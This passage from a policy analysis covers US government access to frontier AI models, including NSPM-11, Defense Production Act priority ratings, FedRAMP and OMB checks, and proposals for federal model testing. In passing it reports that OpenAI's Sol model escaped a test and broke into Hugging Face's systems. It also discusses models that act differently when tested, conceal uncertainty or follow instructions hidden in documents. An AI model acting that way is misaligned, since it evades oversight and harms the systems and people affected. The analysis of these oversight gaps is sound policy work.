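Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the second designation stands despite Anthropic's win in California.

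The Pentagon is moving its classified AI work to other companies' models without waiting for the outcome. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading company keeps changing (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An agency that can switch between several models also has less need for priority access to any one of them.

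### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump made the use of several vendors official policy on 5 June, three days after he signed the early-access order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role on how to buy and use AI. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25. Four of its provisions bear on access:

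- **Speed and choice.** Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their national security staff "without delay". They had 120 days, until 3 October, to update their procurement processes so that they could quickly take on models from multiple vendors.
- **Computing power.** White House officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to develop a roadmap for giving agencies enough advanced computing. It should include high-security AI facilities and a test range, if Congress provides the money.
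- **Control.** Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Termination.** Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule extends to subcontractors. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

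None of this gives an agency the right to be served before other customers. "Without delay" is an instruction to officials, who can follow it by buying faster, and places no duty on a company. The roadmap's other option for dealing with scarce capacity is for the government to get more computing power of its own. Agencies would then compete less with private customers for chips, as long as developers let them run the models in government facilities.

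The control provision comes closest to a priority rule. If a company slows an agency's service at a busy time, it has arguably "degraded" the system, so it might have to slow its private customers first. The memorandum doesn't define "degraded", and the extent of any such duty will depend on the contracts that agencies write. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's policies will become contract requirements.

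Read literally, the provision is also very hard to meet for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. It requires that a company not be able to switch the system off, but whoever runs the servers always can. A contract can penalize the company for doing so but can't remove the ability. Running a copy in a government facility would come closer to meeting the requirement, though the agency would still depend on the company for updates.

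It is less clear whether the memorandum also prohibits limits on use like Anthropic's. Crowell & Moring reads the termination rule as aimed at companies that want such limits, but the memorandum never explicitly requires vendors to accept all lawful uses. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, gives a more careful reading. He argues that the memorandum settles who controls a system once it is in use but not who decides what its users may lawfully do with it.

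The provisions could also conflict. If the company with the best model loses its contracts, national security staff can't get the most advanced models without delay. In the same article, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. The waivers partly solve this problem, because they can cover testing, threat intelligence and operational needs. An agency could use one to keep a model like Mythos for a year, if no other law prohibited it.

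The memorandum doesn't require officials to publish the procurement review or the computing roadmap, so outsiders can't easily check whether they met the deadlines. The Pentagon was already using several vendors before October. By early September, versions of Grok and ChatGPT were available on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work.

But having more models did not necessarily make staff more productive. One official told Vincent they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect a model to an email inbox. The government imposes such restrictions itself, so priority over private customers would not remove them.

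### How a legal priority would work

Title I of the Defense Production Act has long let the government put its own orders first. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes several powers in it. The president can require a company to perform contracts needed for national defence before any others. The government uses this priority power regularly, including for software and IT services. The president can also force a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate" materials, services and facilities among users. The government has rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are largely untested.

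To use the priority power, an agency puts a rating on its order. Commerce Department rules provide for two levels, DO and the higher DX, and both take precedence over unrated orders. The supplier must normally accept a rated order for something it already sells. If it can't otherwise deliver on time, it must postpone work for other customers. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, which for an AI company could include the cloud provider whose chips it rents. The Act generally protects a company from damages claims over delays caused by obeying the rating, so the delayed customers bear their own losses.

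Customers' software sends requests to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), and Rozenshtein thinks a priority rating would move the government's requests to the front of the queue. But ratings were designed for goods with a quantity and a delivery date, while a hosted model handles requests continuously, so an agency would probably have to specify how much capacity it needed and how quickly the model had to respond.

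Suppose a company can process 1,000 requests a second and its private customers use 950. If an agency places a rated order for 100, the company can use its 50 spare requests but has to take another 50 from private customers, who lose about 5% of their service. With an order for 400, they would lose about 37%. But if private customers were using only 600, the company could fill the larger order without affecting them. How much private customers lose when the government goes first therefore depends on spare capacity, which Anthropic and the White House disagreed about.

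A rating would also have addressed the White House's worry about capacity more precisely, because Anthropic could have added its 70 companies and still served agencies first. It could not have addressed the security concern, because a rating determines the order in which a company serves its customers, not who they are. To keep the 70 companies out, the government would have needed another law or the allocation power, which has little precedent.

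The rules also let a supplier reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't accept its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic probably couldn't have used the first ground, because it was already supplying Mythos to about 50 organisations. The second might protect its limits on weapons and surveillance, at least until the department ordered it to accept.

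The Act came up in early 2026 because of those limits. On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Act to make it meet the military's needs. Axios reported the threat, and Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) gave a matching account from people familiar with the meeting, so there is little reason to doubt that Hegseth made it. But he was trying to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied Claude, not to get the Pentagon served before other customers.

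That would have been a much more ambitious use of the law. An expert in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. Rozenshtein thought the government could reasonably argue for removing the contractual limits, since the model would stay the same and the allocation power is very broadly worded. He considered forced retraining harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the Act doesn't clearly let the government demand one. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week and chosen the designation instead.

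Congress had also extended most of the Act's powers only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Any new use of the priority power after that date depends on Congress having renewed it. A House bill, described in the service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, proposed another five years. When the powers lapsed in 2025, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, though they could arguably still place rated orders under some existing ones, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a briefing by another law firm, Haynes Boone.

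### Should the government come first?

The case for government priority is strongest when one model is far ahead of the others and agencies need it to protect systems that many people rely on. If a bank can't get Mythos, its own customers are exposed, but a successful attack on a Treasury payment system could affect the whole country. Agencies can also warn companies and local governments about weaknesses they find. The government could plausibly make this argument about Mythos in April 2026, but the argument weakened within weeks, once GPT-5.5 reached a similar level.

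The main argument against government priority is that agencies can't fix most software flaws themselves. If the NSA finds a flaw in an operating system, it usually needs the developer to write the fix, which then protects government computers along with everyone else's. Giving Mythos to another major software company might therefore do more for federal security than giving agencies more capacity. How much a delay matters depends on who the 70 companies were, because delaying a firm that planned to scan only its own network would affect the public far less than delaying one whose software runs on millions of machines.

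Government priority also creates a conflict of interest if the same officials advise on who else can have the model. In April the government was Anthropic's customer and its opponent in court, and it was also judging whether wider access would be safe. Officials who wanted more capacity for agencies could easily present that wish as a security concern. The NSA may also prefer that fewer people find the flaws it uses against foreign networks. None of this shows that the White House acted in bad faith over Mythos. The Next Web's suggestion that it sought to monopolise the model's abilities goes too far, since about 50 organisations already had access. But the companies that stood to lose from the White House's objection had no formal way to contest it.

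Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Axios that when the government regulates by contract, the agency that negotiates the contract gains a huge amount of power, and the contract's terms effectively become the administration's policy. Other agencies that dislike the result then look for exceptions, she said. She was talking about the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, but private talks about capacity can also effectively set policy for companies that aren't part of them. The issue continued after the April dispute, as the government began helping to choose private recipients in July.

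Reserving a fixed amount of capacity would be easier to defend than objecting to new customers. An agency could contract for that capacity for defensive work, or put a rating on its order if the law allowed, and the developer could sell the rest to anyone who met its security requirements. Private defenders would know how much capacity was left for them. If officials thought a particular company was too risky to have the model, they would have to argue that separately. The developer would also have to tell the government how much capacity it had, which would settle the factual question that Anthropic and the White House left open in April.

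## What must a model pass now before an agency can use it?

Even with a contract and reserved computing capacity, a civilian agency faces three main checks before it can use a hosted model: FedRAMP certification of the cloud service that runs the model, the agency's own authorization to operate, and OMB's rules on buying and using AI. The Pentagon also assigns cloud services "impact levels" based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold.

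None of these checks requires anyone to test the model itself for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, or hidden behaviour, such as acting differently when it detects a test. An agency can choose to run such tests.

| Check | What it examines | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP certification | The security of the cloud service and how it handles data | FedRAMP on the newer route, usually an agency on the older one |
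| Authorization to operate | The risk of running the service with one agency's data | A senior official at that agency |
| OMB's AI rules | High-impact uses of AI, and the terms of purchase | The agency's own programme, purchasing and AI officials |
| Pentagon impact level | Whether a cloud service is secure enough for military data of a given sensitivity | The Defense Information Systems Agency, then the military body that will use the service |

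### FedRAMP certification

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs FedRAMP, which reviews the security of a cloud service once so that agencies can reuse the results. The review includes checks of encryption, access controls, and how the provider fixes flaws and reports incidents.

Companies can currently take one of two routes. The older route, Rev5, requires them to document how they meet a long list of security controls. The newer one, 20x, relies more on automated evidence that the controls work. FedRAMP prefers 20x and will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The assessment firm Schellman explains that FedRAMP itself certifies services on the 20x route.

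Certifications come in four classes. Class A is a new entry level, while B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels, which reflected how much harm a breach could do. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by early November 2026, ChatGPT and about a dozen other products had Class C certifications from the 20x pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government had a Class B. Perplexity, an AI search company, had just earned the first Class C under the final rules. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic, which the Pentagon still listed as a supply-chain risk.

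FedRAMP authorisation has become much faster. GSA estimated in August 2025 that it took about five weeks, compared with an average of more than a year in 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). The following month, FedRAMP (2025) said its final review took under 30 days. Both figures come from the government, and neither covers the time companies spend preparing.

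ChatGPT took longer. FedRAMP (2025) opened a priority track for AI chat services in August 2025 and listed ChatGPT Enterprise first, with a plan for it to reach the low level by early November. On 27 April 2026, eight months after the track opened, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT had reached the moderate level, which covers sensitive but unclassified information.

To get on that track, a service needed business features such as single sign-on, a guarantee that customers' data would stay separate, and either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's chief information officers. None of the criteria covered the model's capabilities or behavior.

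Certification doesn't guarantee security either. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) found that FedRAMP approved one of Microsoft's biggest cloud products although its reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. In 2024 the reviewers complained that Microsoft's documentation lacked detail. The 20x route should help with this problem because it calls for measurements where reviewers in the older process often accepted a written description. But a faster process gives reviewers less time to pursue a company that won't answer their questions.

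FedRAMP covers only cloud services, so an agency that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers needs an authorization to operate but not a FedRAMP certification for the model.

### Adding a new model to a certified service

FedRAMP certifies a service such as ChatGPT Enterprise, and the provider can later change the models inside it. Until recently, agencies had to approve any new model in an approved AI service, according to *Significant Changes*, FedRAMP's guide to the old process. The provider analysed the security impact, an independent assessor wrote a test plan, and the agency's official approved both before the provider made the change. The assessor then tested the result, and the official decided whether to accept it.

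In February 2026 FedRAMP began replacing approval with notification for changes that providers make to their services. Providers would no longer have to "ask the government for permission to improve their own service", according to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026). The approval requirement had encouraged companies to build separate government versions of their products, and FedRAMP wanted agencies to get new capabilities sooner.

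Under the 2026 rules, adding a model to an approved AI service is normally an "adaptive" change, as long as it doesn't expose federal data to new services. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires the provider to notify its government customers within 10 business days after finishing the change. The notice must include the reason for the change, an analysis of its business or security impact, and a summary of any new risks the provider has found. It doesn't have to include tests of the model's capabilities.

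A "transformative" change requires notice at least 30 business days in advance and again at least 10 business days in advance, but not approval. Examples include sending federal data to another company's service or training a model on that data. A modest feature that moves data somewhere new would therefore count as transformative, while a new model could be far better at hacking than its predecessor and still count as adaptive. The provider decides whether a much more capable model "alters the service risk profile", which is one sign of a transformative change. FedRAMP can require advance approval only under a corrective action plan or another agreement.

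This is a sensible way to run a cloud security programme, because providers change their software constantly and waiting for approval can leave agencies with older, less secure versions. But it becomes a problem if officials or the public assume that a FedRAMP-certified AI service contains only models the government has examined.

### The agency's authorization to operate

A certified service can't process an agency's data until a senior official at that agency, the authorizing official, formally accepts the security risk. The official considers details specific to the agency, such as which data staff will enter, who will have accounts and which internal systems the service will connect to. By law, agencies presume that FedRAMP's security assessment is adequate, so they don't have to repeat it, but the official can still refuse to authorize the service.

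This decision has no fixed timetable. An agency can rely mostly on FedRAMP's evidence for a stand-alone drafting chatbot, but it has to do much more of the examination itself before connecting a model to tax or medical records.

The authorisation applies to a system, which may outlast several models. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* tells authorizing officials to account for the risk that a provider will make changes. An official who approved ChatGPT Enterprise in May 2026 therefore accepted, in effect, models that OpenAI had not yet released. If the service allowed it, an agency could keep each new model switched off until its staff had tried it, but FedRAMP's rules don't require agencies to do this.

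Security reviews of this kind also have trouble detecting faults in the model's own behaviour. A model could give a caseworker a false answer and conceal its uncertainty even though the encryption, accounts and logs all worked as the official expected.

### OMB's rules for using and buying AI

OMB's main memorandum on using AI, M-25-21 of April 2025, focuses on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. This would normally include AI used to decide who gets a disability benefit, but not AI used to draft an email.

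Before a high-impact use, an agency must test the system in a way that reflects how it will be used, and assess the likely effects. It must also train its staff, keep people in charge of the decisions, monitor the results and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use, but must report the waiver to OMB. The memorandum doesn't say how long the testing should take.

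Of the civilian rules, M-25-21 comes closest to requiring a test of the model. But an agency testing a model for disability claims would check how often it misread medical records, and would have no reason to check whether it could write malware. If another office in the agency used the same model only for drafting, M-25-21 would not require a test for that use.

The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, deals mainly with contract terms. It tells agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to stop vendors from training publicly available models on non-public government data without explicit consent.

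A later memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, does concern a model's behaviour. It carries out Trump's order against "woke AI" by making "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" conditions of new contracts for large language models. Agencies judge compliance largely from the vendor's documents, including model cards, which describe a model's training, tests and limits. A model card might show that a model is dangerously good at hacking, but the memorandum sets no level of hacking skill that would rule a model out.

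### How GPT-5.6 reached federal users

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest. OpenAI released it broadly on 9 July 2026, after a limited start that the government had requested, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise could use all three versions the next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW, which reported their availability on 4 August in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*.

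It took one day because OpenAI added the models to the service that FedRAMP had certified in April. The article doesn't say which category of change OpenAI used. It was probably the adaptive one, which would have given OpenAI until 24 July to notify its government customers, two weeks after they could start using the models.

Agencies that already had ChatGPT Enterprise, for instance through GSA's OneGov discount programme, could get GPT-5.6 without buying a new product. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services got access to the models in late July. The gap of two or three weeks may be due to the department's own checks or just its rollout schedule.

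Sol was one of the OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Federal customers got access to it on the second day of the attack. OpenAI had loosened the models' safeguards for the test, so the incident doesn't show that the version sold to agencies would have done the same. But it did show what the model could do, and neither the certification nor the notification rules covered that.

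Speaking about the incident on 23 July, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said companies that approached security in that way did not belong in the federal marketplace and "shouldn't be selling" software to anyone. Agencies could still use GPT-5.6 when Nextgov/FCW published its article. The old approval process might have delayed the models, but its assessors would have examined the change to the service, not Sol's hacking ability.

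Government officials had some contact with OpenAI about GPT-5.6 during its limited release in June, but no rule made an agency's use of the model depend on anything those officials learned.

From 24 August, agencies could also get Terra and Luna, but not Sol, through GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government and regulated customers, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). That was 46 days after the public release, so the delay depends heavily on which service an agency uses.

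Features can arrive more slowly than models. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists only the ordinary chat mode for the federal version of ChatGPT. This restriction probably limits the harm from an untested model more than any of the paperwork does, because a model that can only reply in a chat window can't break into anything directly. However, agencies can also use the API to build the same models into their own systems, where they may be able to take actions.

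### The Pentagon's impact levels

A cloud service that handles military data needs a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency at the right impact level. The military body using the service must then sign its own authorization to operate. Impact level 2 covers public and other low-risk information, levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, and level 6 covers secret information. The Pentagon also refers to a level 7 for more highly classified networks. Higher levels require stricter separation from other customers and tighter limits on who can run the service.

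In spring 2026 the War Department, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified level 6 and 7 networks "for lawful operational use". The companies included OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. By then 1.3 million people had used the unclassified GenAI.mil platform in its first five months.

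These approvals have no standard timeline. As a rough guide, the replacement of Claude on classified networks was nearly complete after six months, but that period included contracts and technical work as well as security approvals.

An impact level describes the data a service can hold, so two models with very different abilities can run at the same level. The military's copy of a model may also differ from the commercial one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that companies deploy models on its networks that are "tuned for national security purposes", according to Government Executive's *White House weighs reining in contractors’ control over how agencies use AI*. Tuning can change which requests a model refuses, so safety test results for the commercial version might not apply to the military one.

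### National security systems

OMB's AI memoranda don't cover national security systems, which include classified networks and the systems that agencies use for intelligence, military command and weapons. Until June 2026, President Biden's October 2024 memorandum NSM-25 and the accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* set separate rules for these systems.

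The framework banned agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to make the final decision on someone's immigration status, or to remove human control from actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear weapons. It also listed uses that it presumed to be high-impact, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or running malicious software that could spread by itself.

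Before a high-impact use, an agency had to do three main things:

- **Assess the risks.** It had to document how the system might fail, and could not use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.
- **Test in a realistic setting.** If tests did not confirm that the system worked as intended and that the agency had reduced the risks enough, the agency could not use it.
- **Get an independent evaluation.** People not directly involved in developing the system had to evaluate it for its planned use, but only "to the extent practicable".

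The framework allowed waivers, and agencies applied the rules to themselves. But it was stricter than an ordinary security review, because an agency could not use a system for a purpose if the system had failed its test for that purpose. Like M-25-21, it applied to particular uses of AI, so an agency that used a model only to summarise news reports would probably not have had to test it.

A different part of NSM-25 covered tests for dangerous capabilities. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) assigned the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to lead unclassified tests of frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for the ability to act autonomously, and the Energy Department to lead on nuclear risks. These tests were voluntary for developers, and the memorandum did not make passing them a condition of government use, so even under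 Biden an agency could use a model that nobody had tested for these capabilities.

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The White House gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September, to write a replacement. The replacement was to match the civilian rules in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", which would bring back some testing before high-impact uses. No replacement appears to have been published by early December. Agencies' internal policies may have filled part of the gap, because NSPM-11 requires agencies to update them after the new guidance arrives.

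The committee sets security policy for these systems across government. According to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026), Trump re-established the committee in a separate policy that same June and named the NSA director as the national manager for national security systems. The NSA therefore helps protect the systems on which agencies run AI and helps decide which models count as covered frontier models.

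Critics said the change removed safeguards. EPIC, a privacy group, said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid "lip service" to civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) noted that the memorandum kept its predecessor's language on accountability but dropped the layers of review before deployment. The article also noted that the memorandum limits censorship and surveillance but provides no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty for those limits.

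These criticisms are fair based on the published text, but NSPM-11 still requires agencies to put "rigorous" testing and evaluation in place. It also set a 3 October deadline for defence and intelligence officials to submit standard methods. Those methods could well cover hidden behaviour, because the memorandum calls for AI to be "steerable" and "controllable", so that people can shape its internal behaviour, monitor what it does and correct it. But officials have to publish the methods only "where appropriate", and the memorandum doesn't require a system to pass before anyone uses it. The framework did require this for high-impact uses.

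### State and local governments

FedRAMP and OMB's memoranda bind only federal agencies. States and cities can choose to rely on a FedRAMP certification, and many use similar programmes of their own. GovRAMP, a nonprofit, reviews cloud services for state and local governments. Texas has TX-RAMP for cloud services that handle its agencies' data, and OpenAI's *Product compliance status* lists TX-RAMP approval alongside FedRAMP for the government version of ChatGPT. Like FedRAMP, these programmes examine cloud security and don't test the model itself.

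Some states also have rules for particular uses. Connecticut, for example, requires state agencies to assess an AI system's impact, with a focus on unlawful discrimination, before using it. A small city or county may have no such rule and no staff who could test a model.

In September, OpenAI extended its new federal offer to all state, local and tribal governments, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. The offer waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halves the price of usage, so even a town without the money to evaluate a frontier model can now easily afford to use one.

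## What would an extra federal review add?

A deployment review could test for dangerous capabilities and hidden behaviour, which the existing checks don't do. The most ambitious version discussed in 2026 was ONCD's plan to have the Pentagon lead testing for every level of government, but no published policy has adopted it.

### The plan reported on 4 May

The plan was part of an AI security framework that, according to Axios, would require the Pentagon to lead the tests. Two unnamed sources told Axios the framework was fairly far along. A White House official would not confirm it, and said any policy announcement "will come directly from the president". Axios also warned that specific proposals were changing often. It mentioned the plan again the next day but relied on the same reporting, so those two sources are still the only public evidence for it.

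One of them said that the work had begun before Mythos, which is plausible. Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026) reports that Cairncross told an industry conference in February that ONCD was writing an AI security framework with the White House science office. But he talked about building security into American AI products and apparently did not mention Pentagon tests, so the framework may have been a different project or an early stage of the same one.

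The White House never published a text, so it is unclear which Pentagon office would have run the tests, how long it would have had, what result would have counted as a failure, and whether an updated model would have needed another test.

Even the purpose of the tests is uncertain. Axios described them as assessing the "security vulnerabilities posed by a model". This could mean checking whether an attacker could take control of the model, for instance by hiding instructions in a document it reads. It could also mean checking whether the model could attack other systems, which was the worry about Mythos. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

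### What became of it

The June executive order gave the Pentagon the narrower job of strengthening the defences of its own systems, while CISA does this for civilian agencies and helps state and local governments get security tools. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government, describes this division of work. The guide's list of tasks under the order and NSPM-11 includes no Pentagon test of models for civilian or state use.

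The NSA's part in the early-access scheme is the closest thing to the ONCD plan, since the NSA belongs to the Pentagon. But the NSA tests models before release and only with the developer's consent, and the results don't stop a city or an agency from using a model.

The framework that officials finished in August is secret, so it could address government use, though nothing reported about it suggests that it does. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the administration had not publicly confirmed any conditions on procurement or federal funding. According to CyberScoop, Cairncross said that the administration had tried to avoid making the June order regulatory.

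ONCD reportedly led much of the drafting of that order, so the Pentagon plan may have survived in a weaker form as the early-access scheme. Alternatively, the White House may have dropped it. Either way, ONCD would have struggled to run a national testing programme, because it has only a few dozen staff and had lost some of its AI specialists by June.

### The Pentagon's duty to assess its own models

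Congress had already told the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing the models it uses itself. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires a team from across the department to write a standard assessment framework. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) heads the team. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), sets four deadlines:

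- **1 June 2026:** the team is in place.
- **1 January 2027:** the Pentagon has named organisations to lead on AI in particular areas, such as business systems.
- **1 June 2027:** the assessment framework is finished.
- **1 January 2028:** the Pentagon has assessed all its major AI systems.

The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step. The team closes at the end of 2030, when another part of the department takes over its duties.

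A "major" system has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or the department's other work, and affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil, with over a million users, would probably qualify, but a system used only for research would not.

The framework must include test procedures, performance standards and security requirements, and the team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. The law doesn't specify what happens to a system that performs poorly. It requires procedures for the Pentagon to reuse other agencies' assessments, but it doesn't require civilian agencies to accept the Pentagon's results. Section 1533 could therefore serve as a model for the ONCD plan, but it doesn't authorize that plan.

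Other parts of the act also deal with AI security and testing. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to write a security policy for its AI systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

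These deadlines are long compared with the pace of the technology. Congress allowed more than 17 months for the assessment framework alone. If developers replace their best models every three or four months, four or five generations will have come out by the time the framework is due.

### Four designs

A deployment review could take at least four forms, which find different faults and need very different numbers of tests. For a rough comparison, suppose that four developers each release a new model every three months and update it twice before replacing it, and that 24 large agencies each put every model to ten uses.

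| Design | What it would catch | What it could miss | Tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central test that all agencies reuse | Traits that a model has everywhere, such as hacking skill or different behaviour when it detects a test | Faults that appear only with one agency's data or tasks | 16 |
| A test by each agency | Problems with the agency's own records, accounts and software | Hidden behaviour that takes specialists to find | 384 |
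| A test for each use | Errors in a particular task, such as misreading medical records | Abilities that the task doesn't call for | 3,840 |
| A central retest after each update | New faults, or safeguards that an update has weakened | Anything that the original test could not detect | 32, plus the original 16 |

The inputs are invented, but the differences are so large that better inputs would hardly change the ranking. No one will run thousands of thorough tests a year, so testing individual uses is realistic only if agencies limit it to the important ones, as OMB's rules on high-impact AI already do.

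Central reviewers also have to decide which version of the model to test. One agency might use a model only in a chat window, while another connects it to internal software and lets it take actions. Testing the least restricted version would show the worst the model can do, but the results could mislead an agency that only wants help with its letters.

Retesting before use would require a change to FedRAMP's rules, because a provider can currently report a new model up to 10 business days after adding it. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo about the Pentagon, says there is also no consensus on how often to retest a model that hasn't changed. The memo proposes combining a central repository of tests, testing before the Pentagon awards a contract, further tests in realistic military conditions, and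 repeat tests once a system is in use.

A combination like this also seems the most sensible for civilian agencies. A central body could test for traits that a model has wherever it is used, and each agency could then test its own high-impact uses. The central body would need to report its results in enough detail for an agency to tell whether they apply to its version of the model.

### The case for a common test

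The central part of a review is testing the model for hidden behaviour, and few public bodies could do this themselves. A county with two IT staff, for example, has no realistic way to do it. Brookings, a research institute, studied federal AI inventories from 2023 to 2025 and interviewed technologists from eight agencies. It found that a few large agencies accounted for most AI use and that a shortage of skilled staff was slowing adoption elsewhere. The study was about adopting AI, which is easier than testing a model for hidden behaviour.

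A fault in one popular model could also affect many governments at once. GSA says OpenAI's discounted offer to states and cities also covers all three branches of the federal government, and OpenAI says the offer runs to the end of 2028. If a model in the offer tended to follow instructions hidden in documents, a court, a tax office and a police department could all have the same weakness. Each might see one or two strange results and blame its own staff or settings, but a central tester could look for the fault deliberately and warn everyone.

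However, a central test that missed the fault could make this problem worse, because agencies might stop looking once the model had official approval. This is a reason to publish what the testers examined, as well as whether the model passed.

Supporters can also point to the gap in the mandatory security checks. But developers run their own tests, and CAISI tests some models by agreement. A new review would add less if agencies can already see most of that work and it covers the model version they use.

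### The case against

A new review could easily repeat earlier work. A leading model's developer, CAISI and the NSA may all have tested it before any agency gets it, and a fourth set of hacking tests would probably teach officials little. The reviewers could avoid this by reading the earlier results and testing only what was left out, as section 1533 lets the Pentagon do for its own systems. This would work only if the developers and the other testers shared their results.

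The Pentagon's authority is a more serious problem. The security directives that bind civilian agencies come from CISA, itself a civilian agency, so Pentagon control over their AI would be a large change. The Pentagon would have even less authority over states, because the Supreme Court has held that the federal government can't order them to carry out a federal programme. The federal government could offer states the test results as advice, or perhaps make them a condition of federal money, but it probably couldn't "require" states to take part the way Axios's wording suggests.

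Military testers might also want different things from a model than civilian users do. The Pentagon's January strategy says that responsible AI means using models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A school district may well prefer a model whose developer does set limits. If Pentagon testers applied that definition to everyone, they could mark a model down for limits that other users value. After the dispute with Anthropic, some agencies would also wonder whether a poor result reflected the model or the Pentagon's relations with the company.

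The Pentagon's capacity to do this work is also doubtful. Its responsible-AI office had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that GAO asked 10 parts of the department about one AI use each. In four cases, respondents said that no requirements matched the department's own responsible-AI principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. The Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI, so 10 cases can't show how common these gaps are, but they suggest that the department has much to fix in its own oversight before it reviews anyone else's models.

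The independent office that oversees weapons testing has shrunk too. A reorganisation cut its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office is an obvious place to look for experienced testers, though it might never have tested chatbots.

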